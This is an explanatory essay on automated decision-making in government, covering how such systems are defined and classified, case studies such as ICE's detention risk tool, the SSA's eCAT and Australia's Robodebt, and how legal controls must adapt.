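# Automated decision-making in government: what institutions must change, and why more complex automation raises the stakes

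## What is automated decision-making in government, and what controls was it added to?

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make official decisions or to produce outputs on which those decisions rely. The decisions include whether a family receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes, whether a traveller gets a visa and whether a child protection worker looks into a report. By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers were building expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as logical rules. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, trace present systems back to those programs and to the censuses and civil registers that came before them. In their account, the new development is how many ordinary government processes depend on such tools.

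Sometimes the software decides a case without any official looking at it. More often it provides decision support, meaning it recommends, scores or sorts while a person formally decides.

### Making a decision and informing one

Full automation and decision support are often hard to tell apart in practice, because an official may sign every refusal and still do little more than pass on what the software produced. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), a survey of the Australian state of New South Wales, counts decision support as automated decision-making. It rejects the assumption, which agencies sometimes make, that a person's involvement anywhere in the process takes a system out of that category.

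The definition of automated decision-making determines which systems a rule can cover. In 2018, New York City convened a task force to recommend how the city should govern automated decision systems. According to Levy and colleagues, its members spent several months failing to agree on what the phrase covered, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted.

Canada defines automated decision-making broadly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that only give the officer a score, summary or recommendation. The directive excludes software that only does arithmetic or applies a simple statutory test, such as a minimum age of 18.

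European law considers how heavily the decision-maker relies on the automated output. The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, considered a German credit agency, SCHUFA, which sold banks a score estimating whether a person would repay a loan. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. This right seemed not to cover the agency's scoring, because it was the bank that refused the loan. The court held that the score was a decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to. The case concerned private credit, but the same gap can arise when one public body acts on a score that another body calculated.

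In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US agencies to treat an AI use as "high-impact", and so subject to extra safeguards, when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. Human oversight does not by itself take a use out of that class. A later memorandum from the federal personnel office (OPM), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on whether the official's own reading of the record or the AI output justified the result. On this reading, a description of the software is not enough to classify a tool, because the classification depends on how staff use it. A tool for screening job applications is high-impact in an office where staff approve its results without reading them, and probably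 not in one where they go through the applications themselves.

That leaves agencies a lot of discretion. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk class between 2024 and 2025. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. Friedler has a point, because an auditor can see whether an output reached an official's screen but has to guess how much it influenced the decision.

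### Kinds of system, from written rules to AI agents

The term "AI" is too vague for classifying these systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five classes. It separates two systems only where their technical difference matters in government, for instance because it affects whether a citizen can contest the result or an auditor can inspect the logic.

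Hand-coded systems are rule-based, which means that people write the if-then rules or formulas and the software applies them. Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits, is an example. These systems typically fail because someone coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy while turning it into software. They can contain thousands of intersecting rules, too many for any person to follow. A rule that looks neutral can also discriminate in practice, as when a bar on applicants with more than six months of continuous unemployment excludes women on maternity leave.

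A learned model's method of scoring or classifying cases comes from data. Rystrøm and colleagues divide these models into glass-box systems, where an expert can read what the model learned, and black-box systems. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a glass-box system used in a Pennsylvania county, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each recorded fact a weight and converts the sum into a probability, so an auditor can look up which facts raise a score. Even experts can't readily read what a black-box system learned, so they have to test it by observing its behavior. Face recognition built on deep neural networks is one example. Officials can use it to select people for extra scrutiny, a use that the Canadian directive covers.

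General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data before anyone adapts them to a particular task. An outside company usually does the training, so the agency has less control over the system it runs. New York City used such models for MyCity, a chatbot meant to guide business owners through local rules, but launched it without enough testing on those rules. It wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. MyCity is a borderline example of automated decision-making because it gave guidance and decided no cases. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to a benefits officer would be a clear example.

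An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, within limits set by a person, who also sets the goal. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Estonia's Bürokratt, which is still partly a plan. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the state is adding a language model that can query public databases to answer complex questions. The long-term aim is for Bürokratt to coordinate different agencies' AI agents.

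The order runs from less to more technical complexity, but greater complexity does not always mean greater harm. A wrongly coded formula in a national benefits system can hurt more people than an opaque model in a small office.

### The controls that grew up around human officials

None of this software arrived in an empty space. Public law had already built up a set of controls on officials, and most democracies have some version of each:

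- Legal authority ties every power to a person or body chosen by law, so that someone answers for its use and has to stay within its bounds.
- Limits on discretion, the room the law leaves a decision-maker to judge how a rule applies or what outcome is right, stop officials from acting on whim and also from following a policy so rigidly that they ignore the exceptional case.
- A hearing lets the affected person answer the case against them before someone who has not already made up their mind.
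- Reasons tell the person why the decision went as it did and give a reviewer something to test.
- Supervision by superiors catches mistakes inside the agency and keeps similar cases in step.
- Merits review gives the person a fresh look, by the agency or a tribunal, at whether the decision was right.
- Judicial review has a court examine whether the decision was lawful, which is a narrower question.
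- The ombudsman, an independent official, investigates complaints and recommends remedies, usually without power to compel, and so offers a route to people who cannot afford a court.

Several of these controls check decisions indirectly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces their history in the United States from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. Judges and legislators could not match the expertise of such agencies, so the law settled who held which power, required reasoned decisions on a written record, and forced agencies to disclose what a reviewer would need. A court could then check an agency without redoing its work. This depends on the record fairly describing how somebody reached the decision.

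Whether agencies may leave decisions to software depends partly on national law. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, conclude that American legal doctrine poses no intrinsic barrier, provided that agencies design and use the tools with care. They add that a machine-learning model may be easier to hold to account in one respect, because its designers must state its objective with mathematical precision. Australian law is stricter about discretion. On current authority, when a statute gives an official a choice, the official must actually make it, and an agency that leaves the choice entirely to software risks acting unlawfully.

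### One claim, from application to appeal

Doyle, a hypothetical delivery driver whose hours change from week to week, applies online for a housing allowance that depends on income. Software checks the form for empty mandatory fields and holds it back if it finds any. The Canadian directive does not cover this clerical step.

Next, a data-matching program compares Doyle's name, date of birth and declared income with payroll and tax records. Where spellings differ, it estimates whether two records belong to the same person. A risk-scoring program then estimates the probability of fraud and sends the claim either to a fast queue or to an investigator. Nobody has formally decided anything yet, but Doyle may wait days or months depending on the score.

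The next step is to decide whether Doyle is eligible. A rule-based system may apply the residence and income tests itself, or a language model may summarise the file and recommend approval or refusal to a caseworker. If Doyle qualifies, a formula sets the amount. The Canadian directive treats this kind of calculation as replacing no judgement, which is true only where the statute leaves nothing to interpret. For example, the programmers may well have had to decide for themselves how to average the pay of someone with irregular hours. Software also drafts the letter telling Doyle the result, and if the caseworker sends it unedited, the software has also written the reasons for the decision.

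Eight months later, a new match with tax data suggests that Doyle earned more than the amount on the form. The system recalculates the allowance, records a debt, issues a notice and starts deducting instalments from later payments. Nearly every step so far corresponds to a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the outcome: the ability to apply, the award, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties.

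When Doyle objects, an officer in the same agency reviews the case, perhaps with a software summary of the file. A tribunal can then review it again, a court can examine whether the agency had the power to raise the debt this way, and an ombudsman can take a complaint about the system, as the NSW Ombudsman does for agencies in that state. All of them start from the record of the earlier steps, much of which is software output by this stage.

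### How much governments automate, and why

The US federal government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. For 2025, agencies reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Estimates of growth since 2024 differ because they start from different totals. GovExec gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses, and Brookings gives 69% from roughly 2,100. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did.

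The inventory is also a poor count of automated decisions. It includes plans and retired projects, and only 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many entries, such as NASA's research tools, are not used to make decisions about people. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-written rules, so a federal benefits calculator built like Florida's would not have to be listed. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

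A broader survey in New South Wales, which also counted simpler systems, listed 275 systems in use or planned, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*, a notice of the survey's publication. The true number is probably higher, because participation was voluntary and few departments had a single unit that could see all of their systems.

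Agencies give fairly consistent reasons for automating. One is tight budgets, particularly among local governments in the United States, which Levy and colleagues describe as facing both shrinking transfers from higher levels of government and legal limits on the revenue they can raise themselves. Another is the need to work faster and clear backlogs. The planning department in New South Wales has put 5.6 million Australian dollars into AI to cut councils' workload and shorten development assessments, and OPM recommends AI to help reduce the average federal hiring time to 80 days.

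Coglianese and Lai make the fullest case for automation, and they base it on human weaknesses. Officials tire, forget and favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, or help inspectors find as many as 600% more violators of water pollution rules. These are projections, and an agency would still have to show such gains in daily use, with staff acting on the model's output. But their question is the right one to ask of any tool, which is whether it does a particular task better than the people who do it now.

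Consistency is both a benefit and a risk. Coglianese and Lai point out that when an agency finds an error in a shared system, it may be able to correct the system more easily than it could retrain a large workforce. But until someone finds the error, the system repeats it in every case where it applies.

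## When does a software tool become part of the institution?

A software tool becomes part of an institution when officials rely on it so heavily that changing it changes what the agency does. If staff nearly always accept the output, or can give only the reasons a form has room for, the people who configure the software are making policy, even when an official signs each decision.

Software tools became part of government institutions well before learned models were common there. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in two Dutch agencies whose software used if-then rules. They start from the street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose caseworkers deal with the public in person and have wide discretion. Computers there do little more than store records. In what Bovens and Zouridis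 call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the data and confirm the result, but software assesses each case. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the key staff are the people who design and link the systems.

### Student grants and speeding fines

Until the 1960s, officials at the Dutch education ministry decided each student's grant largely on their own judgement. They had to establish whether an applicant was both gifted and poor, and the ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave some women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The main check was that a superior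 had to sign the decision.

The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating each step created pressure to standardize the one before it. Printed decisions required standard categories, which required a standard assessment, which required the same facts from every student. By the early 1980s the official did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed, but remained formally responsible for the decision.

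In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and a new agency replaced the officials with clerks who typed the forms into a computer. The computer made the decision and printed the letter, and a person looked at the case only if the student formally objected. Students complained, staff found the work dull, and the agency reorganised again around 1996. Applicants began to enter their own data, and the agency linked its system to tax and municipal records, so the typing jobs began to disappear too.

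Traffic enforcement changed much more suddenly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and several people could take the circumstances into account. A police officer could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge heard the remaining cases. The police and prosecutors had computerised their records from the late 1970s but still exercised this judgement. Then the government moved these offences into administrative law, with fixed fines, and introduced a large information system at the same time. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff entered the data, and a new collection agency, the CJIB, sent out fines without anyone assessing the case. Drivers could still appeal to a person, but that person had less power to help, because the new law no longer let prosecutors reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign was missing.

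In both cases the law changed along with the software. Politicians approved the new rules and paid for the computers, but Bovens and Zouridis say the politicians never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency.

### What coded rules do better

Much of this was an improvement. A program that has no field for cars cannot penalise a student for owning one, and it gives the same grant to two students with the same recorded facts. Bovens and Zouridis accept that the system-level agency is close to ideal by the standards of Max Weber or Friedrich Hayek, who worried about the arbitrary power of officials. It applies the law as written and leaves hardly any room for favouritism.

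Coding a rule can also expose it. The lower grant for women survived as an informal office habit. To keep it in an automated system, somebody would have had to write it down, and then a student or a court could have challenged it. But people outside the agency can challenge a coded rule only if they can find out what the code contains.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy improves as well. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors came in cases where the system supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on the system too much. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency may therefore be the worst of their three types, an uncomfortable conclusion for governments that keep a person at the screen as a safeguard.

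These gains depend on the kind of law. A statute with an if-then structure translates into software more easily than one that tells officials to weigh several interests, and cases with unusual facts are also hard to translate. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a system can be so rigid that it becomes arbitrary, giving the same answer to people whose circumstances differ in ways that ought to matter. For example, a driver who speeds where a sign is missing gets the same fine as one who ignored the sign.

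### Where the discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis mainly argue that discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned statutes into code. These staff had to choose definitions, make vague terms precise and decide how one process would feed another. The student grants system, for instance, contained a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The programmers who decided how to average Doyle's irregular pay had the same kind of power. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income to raise debts against benefit recipients, showed how much harm this power can do.

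A designer's choice affects everyone to whom the rule applies, so it is closer to legislation than a caseworker's choice, which affects one person, who can appeal. Bovens and Zouridis therefore see design choices mainly as a problem of political control, and ask who checks the developers and who holds them accountable for how they interpret the law. The controls described earlier, such as hearings and merits review, mostly apply after a decision in a single case. They can expose a bad design choice, as the travel expenses case did, but only after the system has applied it to many people.

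They therefore propose that, before a new scheme starts, parliament should get a review of how the agency plans to turn the rules into software and what policy choices that involves. Agencies would also report on their systems and the links between them. Since few members of parliament have the expertise to judge such reports, an audit office or a separate supervisor might inspect the systems.

Other proposals deal with rigidity. Hardship clauses would let people raise circumstances that the software does not cover, and a charter would guarantee that a staff member looks at their situation on request. Customer panels would help the agency find where its rules produce unjust results. Agencies would also publish their forms, decision trees and checklists online, so that citizens could check a decision and challenge the interpretation behind it in court.

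*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up to the 2002 paper, describes agencies that had automated further and now depended on each other's data. In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions, using birth records from the municipalities. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year, and the resulting income figures went into a national database that other agencies used for means-tested payments. People handled the remaining cases, which the software usually selected. This corrects the 2002 paper, which had put human involvement in individual cases at "none".

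Their account of who holds discretion had also become more complicated. At the CJIB, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and regularly proposed changes to the system. Data analysts, a newer profession, looked for patterns that might indicate fraud or show which debts were worth chasing. Managers and ministers still had to approve these proposals, so they kept formal authority. Front-line staff also kept some discretion, because in complicated areas of law they could influence the result by how they entered the facts. Zouridis and colleagues report one study that concluded automation had hidden front-line discretion rather than moved it.

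Their findings also cast doubt on the earlier remedy of publishing decision trees. In the child benefit and tax systems, the decision rules were almost impossible to trace. The software had grown by additions over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the code. An agency in that position would have to reconstruct its own policy from the code before it could publish a decision tree.

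### Removing a recommendation: the US detention tool

The Dutch agencies automated under laws that suited the software. Changing a software tool's settings can also shift policy, even if the law stays the same and officials keep their formal discretion.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain someone. The tool assesses the risk that the person will abscond or endanger the public. It originally had three outputs: detain, release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release". It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said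 it had made the change to bring the process into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a jump in outcomes at the moment of a sudden change. The mix of people ICE arrests is unlikely to change much overnight, so a sharp break on that date probably comes from the new settings. The share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

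Officers could still order a release. They overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release someone.

Before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, so they weren't simply deferring to a computer. Hausman suggests that the reason may be their lack of independence, since ICE officers answer to their supervisors in a way that judges who set bail do not. Officers seem to have followed the tool most when its output matched what the agency wanted.

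Because ICE changed several settings at once, Hausman could not separate the effect of new flight-risk scores from that of the missing recommendation. The data also lacked demographic details, so they cannot show whether some groups lost more than others.

A declaration filed in a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) gives figures for people whom the tool rated as a low risk both of flight and to public safety. Up to the date of the change, ICE detained 465 of 874 of them without bond, or about 53%. Afterwards it detained 310 of 322, or more than 96%. These figures show that a low score had almost stopped making a difference. They are weaker evidence of cause than Hausman's estimate, because they are totals for whole periods and enforcement policy was also changing in other ways.

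This does not make risk scoring unsuitable for detention decisions in general. Chugh (2022) argues that risk-scoring tools can improve due process for detained noncitizens, which seems possible where a low score gives the detainee a real argument for release. After June 2017, ICE's tool still calculated risk but could no longer recommend release for anyone.

### Screens and required fields: the disability tool eCAT

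Software can also affect decisions without recommending anything, by structuring how officials reason and what they record. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. State examiners usually make the initial decision, following five steps set by regulation. They ask whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches one on an official list, whether the claimant could still do their past work, and whether they could do any other job.

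The SSA's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, eCAT, takes examiners through these steps on a series of screens with required fields. Each answer affects which questions come next. If an examiner enters that the claimant is working, for example, questions about the work follow. At the end, eCAT produces a standard document called the Disability Determination Explanation, which sets out the reasons for the decision.

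Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that this design affects what courts can review. If the law allows a line of reasoning but the screens make it hard or impossible to use, that reasoning will be missing from the explanation, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to consider it.

Talbert's main example is a software update that stopped examiners from using one of the SSA's medical-vocational rules, number 204.00, to settle a claim. These rules use a claimant's remaining physical capacity, age, education and work experience to indicate whether the person counts as disabled. The SSA made the change through the software without amending the regulation.

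The example is weaker than it looks. The Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), part of the manual for examiners, states that rule 204.00 can guide a decision but never determines it. If that was already the policy at the time of the update, the software merely prevented a mistake.

Early audits provide better evidence of what eCAT did. For *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided without a medical consultant's signature. Examiners allowed 39.1% of the claims processed with eCAT and 50.0% of those processed without it. The two groups of claims had similar characteristics, but the claims had not been randomly assigned. Only 134 were processed without eCAT, so the margin of error on the gap is about ten percentage points either way.

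The auditors found 11 instances in which an examiner working without eCAT had failed to address an issue that policy required, such as the credibility of the claimant's account of their symptoms. They found none among the claims processed with eCAT. The tool therefore improved legal compliance, but the auditors did not check whether the decisions were correct. The lower allowance rate could mean that eCAT prevented unjustified awards or that it led examiners to deny justified ones.

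Of the 52 judges and attorney advisers who answered the auditors' questions, 36 thought the explanations were sufficient to follow how the examiner had reached a decision. But an explanation can be easy to follow without describing how the examiner actually decided. *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), an SSA Office of the Inspector General audit from six months earlier, described offices that had missed the SSA team's training. Most examiners there made the decision first and filled in eCAT afterwards, and the document did not always contain their full rationale. In those offices the software shaped the record far more than the decision. A reviewer would have seen what looked like step-by-step reasoning, even though the examiner had reached the result some other way.

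Appeals reduce the danger for some claimants. An administrative law judge can hold a hearing and reach a different result, and in 2010 SSA hearing offices allowed 71.3% of the claims they decided. Gaps in the first explanation therefore probably do the most harm to people who never appeal a refusal.

*Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026), part of the Social Security Administration's current manual, still requires the explanation, although the screens it mentions belong to a newer program, the Disability Case Processing System. Examiners must send a case note to the explanation if it is material to the decision, and to a separate worksheet if it is not. The record therefore still depends on both the software's design and the examiner's view of what is material.

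### When should a design choice count as a rule?

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt one that binds people. Courts look at whether a policy is binding in practice, whatever the agency calls it. Rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure are exempt, and software can look like procedure. Talbert proposes treating a system's design as a potential rule where three conditions hold together:

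- Officials have to use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits the lines of reasoning that the law allows, and does so across cases.
- That structure becomes part of the official record that courts review.

An agency whose system met this test would have to disclose how the screens control the order of decisions and the content of the record. Before making a change that would substantially alter the available reasoning or the pattern of outcomes, it would have to consider whether the law required public notice and comment. It would not have to publish its source code or consider notice and comment for minor changes to the interface.

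An agency could reply that a tool like eCAT only organises work, because an examiner still judges each claim on its evidence. Talbert answers that the constraint is in place before anyone opens a case, that it applies to every case and that the examiner cannot change it. The same is true of many paper forms, and few people would want a public consultation on every form. But an official can write in the margin of a paper form, and some software allows nothing similar. eCAT has text boxes for explanations, so the agency's reply has some force. It would be much weaker for a system that accepted only a fixed list of reasons.

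The reply also relies on the assumption that the way work is organised doesn't affect the outcome, which political scientists have long disputed. In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, draws on a theory that legislatures use procedure to steer agencies. According to this theory, legislators make some results more likely by deciding what information officials must gather and how they must justify their decisions, without monitoring every decision. McCubbins argues that the software systems that supply an algorithm's data and control its deployment can limit its behaviour in a similar way. If this is right, an agency that calls its tool procedural still has to show that the tool doesn't favour one result over another.

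The detention tool shows another weakness in the test. Talbert says the 2017 change removed an outcome, but ICE removed only a recommendation. Officers could still lawfully release people, and did so in about 5% of cases. A court that read the second condition strictly might decide that the change had not limited anyone's lawful reasoning, even though releases had halved. It would make more sense to let a large effect on outcomes satisfy that condition, even if the software doesn't formally rule out any option.

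An agency would then need to estimate the effect of a system change before approving it. Hausman's estimate appeared more than seven years after ICE changed its settings, too late to help anyone detained in 2017.

### Are algorithms themselves institutions?

Virgílio Almeida, Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras go further and treat algorithms themselves as institutions. Social scientists use the word "institution" for organisations and also for lasting rules that shape how people behave, such as electoral systems or property law. An algorithm that determines who gets a benefit, and what people must do to qualify, can fit that second description.

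This view adds to the account of Bovens and Zouridis, who ask which people hold the discretion. In the old Dutch benefit and tax systems, that question may have no satisfactory answer, because many programmers had added to the software over the years, and no current member of staff had chosen the rules as a whole or could even list them. Institutions often develop this way, through small decisions that later become hard to undo. Neither replacing the head of IT nor giving caseworkers a new instruction would change the policy.

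But the view goes too far if it treats the code alone as the institution. Before June 2017, ICE's tool could recommend release, but officers ignored that recommendation most of the time. In SSA offices that had not received training, examiners decided claims without eCAT, even though it contained all five steps. Whether a tool is part of the institution depends on how staff use it, which is also what matters in the federal test for high-impact uses. How staff use it depends on training, supervision and what happens to those who disagree with it.

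An agency can find this out by recording how often staff depart from each kind of output and whether supervisors let those decisions stand. ICE officers often rejected their tool's advice, but nearly all of those rejections went against release. Without that breakdown, the total number of overrides would have looked reassuring.

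## What goes wrong when an agency automates and leaves its controls unchanged?

Many controls on government decisions depend on an official who handles the case and may notice an error. If an agency automates that official's work and changes nothing else, errors pass unchecked at that stage, and the remaining controls correct a few cases while the software repeats the mistake in the rest. Three Australian failures show this happening with very simple rules. Robodebt divided a yearly income figure by the number of fortnights. An immigration system cancelled a man's visa because of an incomplete entry in his file. The Targeted Compliance Framework ran on a large and complex IT system, but the harm came from a simple step that cancelled a benefit as soon as an official recorded a failure. All three systems were rule-based, so the US government's definition of AI would not have covered them.

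### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office instead held the total that each employer had paid the person over a year or part of a year. Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, a mismatch used to be only the start of an investigation. Each year, staff chose about 20,000 files that were especially likely to show an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the records still didn't match, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

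Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the department dropped most of that work. It sent recipients the employer's figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their actual income. The department then raised a debt for any benefit they would not have been entitled to on that income.

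Suppose that someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the next 13 while earning nothing. This person has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit rules ignore the first A$150 of income a fortnight and take away 50 cents for every dollar above it. (These two figures are only illustrative.) For each fortnight on benefit, the supposed overpayment is:

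0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a false debt of A$5,525. Human Services also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had entered the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights worked. But employers were allowed to give just the financial year. A person could therefore appear to owe thousands of dollars because an employer had not entered exact dates on a tax form.

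The method was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income, so that people get help in the fortnights when they need it. An average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Deanna Amato challenged her A$2,754 debt in the Federal Court on this ground. Victoria Legal Aid recounts that the government had sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not answer, and seized her tax refund. The government conceded the case in November 2019. According to the court's orders, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. The penalty and the seizure were also unlawful.

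The legal flaw was already present in the manual version that Human Services ran in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

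Under the old process, Human Services had to gather evidence of a debt before raising one. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want an old boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

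The department also made it hard to ask for help. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected most cases to end in averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaged income.

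Replying could do a recipient as much harm as not replying. The online form showed the employer's name and the total pay for the period. Many people confirmed the total because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average it across the whole period, even if they had worked for only part of it.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who had passed up the chance to provide better information. Although the process formally resembled a hearing because everyone could respond before the department raised a debt, silence was not evidence of what a person earned. People may not reply because they have moved house or because they are hiding income. An invitation to respond protects them only if it reaches them and they know how the agency will use their answer.

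### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

The first warning came before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A brief to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

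The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that a Social Services official had later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

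The effects became public in December 2016 and January 2017, when news reports described a young man's suicide and people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017 after many complaints. Social Services supplied new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the department's first reply left out the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that step. Human Services also withheld material, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's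 *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many technical problems but concluded that the system's business rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report against anyone who questioned the scheme. The Royal Commission judged that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The departments' dishonesty only partly explains this failure. By the end, the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory legal advices. It had also drafted a passage on legality but left it out of the report, even though an ombudsman can publish doubts without having the power to compel an agency.

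On merits review, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal identified the error and set aside some debts because averaging could not, by itself, prove what a person had earned. Under the departments' own arrangements, Human Services should have referred these rulings to Social Services so that it could consider an appeal. Instead, Human Services followed the tribunal's order in each case and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that tribunal review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

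Human Services took the same approach in court. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and neither department acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton sought judicial review in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Amato case and advice in September 2019 from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finally changed the government's position. On 19 November a minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged data.

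When an appeal succeeds because a formula is wrong, the ruling is evidence about every case in which the agency used that formula, whereas a caseworker's mistake may require correcting only one decision. Human Services treated each ruling as if it concerned a caseworker's mistake, even though its arrangements required it to refer such rulings.

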